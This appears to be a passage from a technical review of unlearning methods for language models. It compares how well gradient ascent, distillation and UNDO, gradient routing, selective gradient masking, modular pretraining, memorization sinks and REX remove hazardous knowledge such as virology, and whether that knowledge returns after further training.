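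To test for cause and effect, the team reworded questions to raise or lower their scores, and recall changed as the correlations predicted. But in the gradient-ascent models, recall before rewording was 13 percent on the questions chosen for their low scores and 37 percent on those chosen for their high scores. A negative correlation would predict the opposite, so the rewording test is hard to interpret.

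The study covers only facts the models were supposed to lose. If shared weights explain the reversal, gradient ascent should also do the most damage to retained facts closely connected to the target. For virology, those would include much of immunology.

### Wider edits cost more

Damage to related facts tends to follow whole directions, which is a reason to edit directions rather than individual weights. Sondej and Yang tried to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France without disturbing what it knew about Madrid, and they used the damage to a third fact, about Rome, to predict which parts of a weight matrix to leave alone. When they protected whole rows and columns instead of individual weights, the damage to the Madrid fact fell from 33 to 5 percent of the intended effect, measured on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Each row or column corresponds to one entry in the list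 of gradients or activations, so the damage follows patterns in those lists. Removing shared directions, which can combine many entries, worked even better.

The damage also depends on the size of the edit. Das and Roy varied how many weights LOCUS could change in the chosen components of Qwen3-8B. The model's average score on WMDP's three subjects was 53.7 percent with 0.1 percent of the weights changed and 41.2 percent with 1 percent changed. At 1 percent, general ability was 96.1 percent of the original by the paper's own measure. Changing 5 percent lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, while general ability fell to 91.8 percent. This last step lost the most general ability for each point of WMDP reduction, as one would expect if the remaining knowledge overlaps more with everything else.

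### Suppression and deletion

A model can stop giving an answer because it no longer has the information or because something blocks the information from reaching the output. Its answers may look the same either way.

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the right answer is 1. In one model, u is 1 and v is 0, so the output is 0. In a second model, both weights are 0.01, so the output is 0.0001, almost the same. If we train both models on the right answer, moving each weight at every step by 0.1 times the gradient of the squared error, the first model's output passes 0.5 after three steps and the second's after 25. The first model still had a useful value of u and only needed to increase v, while the second had to increase both weights from near zero.

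Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same difference in real networks. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A model trained from random weights to copy the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

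The usual standard of success is that the model behaves like one trained without the forget set. The bilingual model came very close to that standard with its Korean largely intact, which is a serious problem for the standard.

In most published tests, including the one by Deeb and Roger, removed knowledge comes back after a short period of further training. Das and Roy compared several methods starting from about the same score. Hazardous knowledge came back after all of them, though more slowly after LOCUS. Lee and colleagues report that even methods designed to resist relearning became much less effective as the training got longer.

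Removed knowledge can return without anyone trying to restore it. Sondej and Yang cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally bring back hidden abilities. They also cite a study in which researchers deleted the neurons for a concept, and the model quickly relearned it by reusing neurons with similar meanings. A company could therefore remove some virology knowledge from a model, then unintentionally restore part of it while adapting the model for a customer.

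### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

The random-weights result suggests training a new model only to match the unlearned model's outputs as a remedy. The new model can't copy knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. Companies already use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with one of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled the result into a new model of the same size. The new models were much slower to relearn Korean or multiplication, in some cases almost as slow as models that had never seen them. The distillation text still included Korean, but this did little harm because the new model learned to match the unlearned model's uninformative predictions, not the text itself.

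A model distilled from an unlearned model can inherit its collateral damage, which distillation doesn't repair. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model solved 87.5 percent of addition and subtraction problems. The best unlearning method reduced that accuracy to about 80 percent and left accuracy on multiplication and division at 1.3 percent. RMU reduced addition and subtraction to about 62 percent and left multiplication and division at 6.8 percent, and the model distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

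Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. The method, called UNDO, then trains the damaged model to match the undamaged one. They score its resistance to relearning by

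$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each P is performance on the unwanted ability after the same further training. A score of 0 means that UNDO was no better than ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that it was as good as training from scratch on filtered data.

More damage made the removal more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, even damage of α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered training with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only about 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. UNDO is worthwhile for a small model, but applying it to a large one still takes most of the compute needed to train the model again.

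UNDO worked less well on hazardous knowledge. The team applied it to Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25, after unlearning WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material. The model relearned the material more slowly in every case, but it scored about 4.9 points lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between lasting forgetting and general ability. Stronger damage lowered the MMLU score further, even after repair, from 55 percent with no damage to 37 percent with α = 0.35 and 25 percent, the same as guessing, with α = 0.6.

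Lee and colleagues blame too little training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the two trillion used in its original training. In the small language models, repair at α = 0.6 had taken about 35 percent of the original data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. A large developer could afford that, but we can only guess whether it would work as well. English and Korean are also much easier to tell apart than virology and immunology.

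The team also had trouble with the forget and retain texts. WMDP's original collections differ in so many incidental ways that unlearning methods could apparently succeed in training by telling the two kinds of document apart, without much changing the model's answers to the test questions. The team had to rewrite both collections as questions and answers in the same format. A spectral edit computed from such collections could go wrong in the same way, by finding directions that represent a style of document rather than the knowledge to be removed.

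### Why narrow changes reverse

Curvature helps explain why further training on unrelated text can undo a change. If training moves the weights by a small step δ, the loss on some earlier task changes by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where g is the gradient of that loss and H is the matrix of its curvatures. The first term is large when the new training directly opposes the old. The second can be large even when there is no conflict, because any step in a sharply curved direction leads away from a good solution. With a gradient of zero, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100.

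*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures the two terms in Pythia-70M. The researchers fine-tuned the model on mixtures of new and original training data in different proportions, then resumed training on the original data and tracked how the fine-tuned behavior faded. The curvature term contributed more to the fading when the mixture had a higher proportion of new data. The loss had become sharper specifically along the direction that the later training moved the weights. Curvature could therefore erase the new behavior even when the two kinds of training didn't push the weights in opposite directions.

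Unlearning is usually a narrow change, often based on a few hundred sentences or questions, so it may be fragile for the same reason. However, the study did not test unlearning, and a model with 70 million parameters is less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) provides some related evidence from a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, as it trains on mixtures of mathematics and general web text. When mathematics made up most of the mixture, the loss on web text was about ten times as sharp as the loss on other tasks. This evidence concerns the abilities a model loses during fine-tuning, though, not the reversal of what fine-tuning taught it.

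Curvature also explains accidental reversal better than it explains deliberate relearning. Training a model on virology directly opposes the unlearning through the first term, and low curvature would only slow this down.

The same formula describes collateral damage if L is the loss on retained text. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses it to show that, for small weight changes, the damage to pretrained ability depends on the squared distance the weights move and the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is a hundredth as high, the weights can move ten times as far for the same damage. This is the argument for unlearning in flat directions, as *CurvDelta* does.

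Edits along flat directions may also survive later training on unrelated text, which is unlikely to change the weights much in those directions. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves a version of this for skills in an idealized model. If a skill depends on specialized features that the later data never uses, the gradient along those features is zero and the skill survives. A removal confined to such features should survive for the same reason. This could explain why forgetting with CIR, which avoids shared directions, largely held up when Sondej and Yang trained the model on other facts from the same field. But if an unlearning method only blocks the output, later training would also preserve any specialized knowledge behind the block, and the model could use that knowledge again if the block failed.

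### Which spectral edits have faced further training

Few spectral edits have met a demanding test of durability.

| Edit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIR | Training on other facts from the same field | Most of the forgetting lasted |
| LOCUS | Training on the removed subject | Accuracy returned more slowly, but most of it returned |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning | Training on hazardous text | No recovery, but the model had lost very little |
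| CurvDelta | None | Unknown |
| Curvature edit and plain SVD cut | Altered prompts | The length of recited text roughly doubled |

Merullo and colleagues expect memorized text to resurface after further training. Bernstein and colleagues measured their image classifiers right after cutting the low end of the Fisher spectrum. LASER aims for better accuracy and FRONT for better starting weights, so neither should be judged by whether removal lasts.

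A spectral cut deletes part of a weight matrix, but like ordinary unlearning, it may only suppress the knowledge in the model as a whole when it edits just a few layers, much as setting v to zero did in the two-weight model. The curvature edit changes only three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers, and the planted experiments showed that many layers can hold enough to reproduce a memorized example.

Small edits also leave little to relearn. LOCUS gets most of its effect from about eight directions per matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the response to eight input directions amounts to 32,768 numbers, or 0.2 percent of the total. Distillation into a new model takes far more compute, but it replaces every weight and so leaves no old structure to reconnect.

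This seems to conflict with Sondej and Yang's finding that the most precise forgetting lasted longest, but the two results can be reconciled because the tests differ. Training on other facts has little effect on the weights that a precise edit changed, so the forgetting lasts. Training on the removed subject changes those weights directly, so a small edit may be quickly reversed. Such deliberate relearning is mainly a danger once a company has published the model's weights.

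Lee and colleagues' robustness score would be a good way to test the curvature edit. Researchers could train a small model on a subject, remove the subject with the edit, and compare how fast the edited model relearns it with how fast a model trained on data filtered to exclude the subject learns it. They would also need to compare the edit with an ordinary unlearning method that starts from the same level of forgetting and the same general ability. Otherwise, the edit could look durable only because it damaged the model too badly to learn anything quickly.

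## Training a model so that knowledge can be cut out

The methods described so far search a finished model for a separation between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. A developer who controls training can instead create the separation by choosing in advance which weights will learn a hazardous subject, and then delete those weights after training. Example-tied dropout did this for individual images. Newer methods do it for whole subjects in language models, and one of them works on models that have already been pretrained.

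### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the update for an example x becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\;m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where m(x) is 1 for the weights that x may change and 0 for the rest. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions, so the mask affects only what it learns. If virology papers can change only a small group of designated weights, deleting that group should remove most of what the papers taught.

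The main test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to the model, used gradient routing to direct learning from the forget stories toward them, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When every forget story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the most durable removal. When some labels were missing, the model trained with gradient routing forgot more than the one trained on filtered data, even after retraining on 64 forget stories, but it did worse on the other stories.

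A filter lets every unlabeled story through, and the model learns from it as usual. Cloud and colleagues propose that routing "absorbs" such stories. Suppose the right output is 1 and the designated weights already supply 0.9 of it after training on labeled stories. The remaining error is 0.1 instead of 1, so with a squared-error loss the gradients are a tenth as large and the rest of the network has little left to learn. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry of the internal state, and that entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

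They also routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the designated neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts, so the rest of the model had evidently come to depend on those neurons. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two documents. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. The method therefore separated biology from general ability but removed only a modest amount of biology knowledge, since a rise of 0.18 means the model gives the right token about a sixth less probability.

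### Learning to manage without the designated weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking as a stricter version of gradient routing. The method deals with that dependence during training by designating some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and treating three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
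|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | All | Designated only |
| Labeled as something else | All but the designated | All but the designated |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second rule gives the model practice at working without the designated weights, so deleting them later does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to be removed. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the model after removal was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage stayed at or below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, and it shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

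For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a higher figure means worse performance.

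| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more general text. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter, but it lost far more of them than the weak filter did. Absorption probably drew some medicine into the designated weights along with the unlabeled biology.

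The removal was hard to reverse. Fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text took 350 steps to return the loss on biology text to its ordinary level, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 steps after unlearning with RMU. But when Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general ability, the loss on biology at first recovered faster after masking than after weak filtering, which suggests that part of the removal was shallow. All these results measure loss on text because the models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test.

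### Several subjects in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own removable module beside the ordinary feed-forward layer. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so one training run yields 16 combinations of subjects.

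With every label present, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. The deletion also resisted fine-tuning on half a million tokens of the deleted subject, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed an ordinary unlearning method. With half the labels missing, the model's average loss on deleted subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. The 60 percent figure doesn't mean that the model kept 60 percent of its knowledge of those subjects, because general text teaches much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper.

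The pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After deletion, larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the deleted subjects. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones. As of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not applied the method to its production models.

A simpler approach trains the model on general text alone, then trains a small add-on for each hazardous subject. It did nearly as well when all the labels were present. However, the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active, and missing labels hurt this approach as much as they hurt filtering.

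### Sinks for memorized text

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) applies a similar idea to passages that appear many times in the training data. The researchers first tried plain gradient masking, in which repeated passages update one group of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text updates the general neurons. The model learned more slowly because its general neurons weren't updated on the repeated passages. Deleting the memorization neurons also did more harm the longer the model trained, because the general neurons had adapted to their presence.

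Their solution shares 70 percent of the feed-forward neurons across all text and makes the rest a pool of "sinks". Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same 30 percent of the pool every time the passage appears. Both these sinks and the shared neurons learn from the passage. Between appearances, training on other text tends to overwrite the passage in the shared neurons, but it disturbs the sinks less because they are active less often. The sinks therefore still predict the passage when it returns, so training does little to store it in the shared neurons again.

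In a small test, the model was trained on 100 stories repeated 128 times each, along with 20,000 other stories. Deleting the whole pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them. The model performed about as well as an ordinary model on new stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deletion closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Those models also predicted new stories at least as well as models trained on each story only once.

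The method needs no subject labels, but it requires identifying repeated passages. It still worked when passages had the wrong identifier in 10 percent of their appearances, but isolated memorization much less effectively at 50 percent. Like the curvature edit, it removes memorized text in bulk. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) instead isolates knowledge by source, and reports an average score of 56.0 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5 percent for a standard model.

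### Moving knowledge after pretraining

All these methods require training from scratch, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) reports a way to relocate knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

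The method, REX, finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most relative to general text. It copies them and scales down the originals. In a further round of training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts and runs without the copies. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep other text away from them. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains. For biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, moving the knowledge into the copies took about 273 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses.

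The last column of the table shows the biology score after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the team had removed life-science material.

| Qwen3.5 model | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% | Not reported |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% | 63.0% |
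| RMU alone, same settings | 41.6% | 81.8% | 78.8% |

Relocation concentrated some of the knowledge in the copies. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 78.9. But in Qwen3.5, deletion alone left a score of 62.9 percent, so much of the knowledge was still in the original weights, and RMU accounted for most of the drop in score.

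The fine-tuning results suggest which part lasts. Instructions without any life science could hardly have taught the model much biology, yet its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 percent, almost exactly where it had been before RMU. In Intern-S2 the two figures were 64.6 and 64.3. In both models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression and left the deletion in place. (In Gemma 4 the score rose only to 55.7 percent, well below the 70.2 percent before RMU.)

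Jin and colleagues report a better result for the developer's own fine-tuning. The Qwen3.5 score is only 42.8 percent if the copies stay attached during fine-tuning and the developer deletes them afterward. That is useful to a company preparing a model for release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the relevant figure for their fine-tuning is 63.0 percent. The team did not test deliberate retraining on hazardous biology.

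Jin and colleagues report that the MMLU score fell by less than 3 points, but they compare the edited model with the same model before the copies were removed. Compared with the original model, the score fell by 5.2 points. More than half of that loss comes from ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent. Similarly, removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the overall MMLU score by only 1.7 points, but accuracy in the four computer science subjects fell from 81.8 to 58.5 percent.

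### What this implies for spectral edits

If changing only which weights learn from a piece of knowledge can make it separable, then entanglement in an ordinary model comes at least partly from ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Suppose a memorized passage activates one feature that all text shares and one that is unique to the passage, so its input is (1, 1), and the output should be 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (0.5, 0.5) because every update changes both weights equally. The weights (0, 1) would fit the passage just as well and would allow it to be deleted without affecting the shared feature, but training doesn't reach them. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified two-layer network.

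Other choices in pretraining may matter too. Bruijns (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, suggests that imbalanced training curricula can lead to more separate internal representations. A spectral edit that fails on one model might therefore work on another with the same architecture but different training. The damage from ordinary unlearning varied in the same way across Wybitul and colleagues' six models.

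Once training has put knowledge of a subject in designated weights, the developer doesn't need a spectrum to find it. Such models would still be a good test of spectral methods. Researchers could hide the location, compute a curvature ranking with and without a forget set, and check whether either ranking picks out the designated weights.

Training may not be able to separate every subject, though. A model that understands immunology can work out some virology without having read a virology paper. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap substantially. The losses in medicine after selective gradient masking, and in biology and health after REX, are consistent with this limit, though better labels might reduce them.

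### What it costs

The developer must decide what to isolate before or during training and label enough examples of it. Labeling is expensive at this scale. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but fewer than half the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that running classifiers on individual tokens takes only a small fraction of pretraining compute, which would help all these methods. Tests of how the methods handle missing labels mostly removed labels at random, while a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document every time. Absorption may work less well on documents unlike any of the labeled ones.

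Designated weights also take up capacity. Roland and colleagues' modules add up to 10 percent to the active feed-forward parameters. Selective gradient masking reserves existing weights instead, with a compute penalty of about 5 percent on general topics. A developer who also wants a full version for trusted users faces a further tradeoff. The strictest form of masking left the Wikipedia model poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. A looser form reduced that penalty to 30 percent but made removal less effective, with a penalty after deletion of 88 percent instead of 99.

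The methods that require training from scratch can't be used on an existing model. REX can, if the model uses experts and the developer is willing to train it further, but it can't change copies of the original that people have already downloaded.
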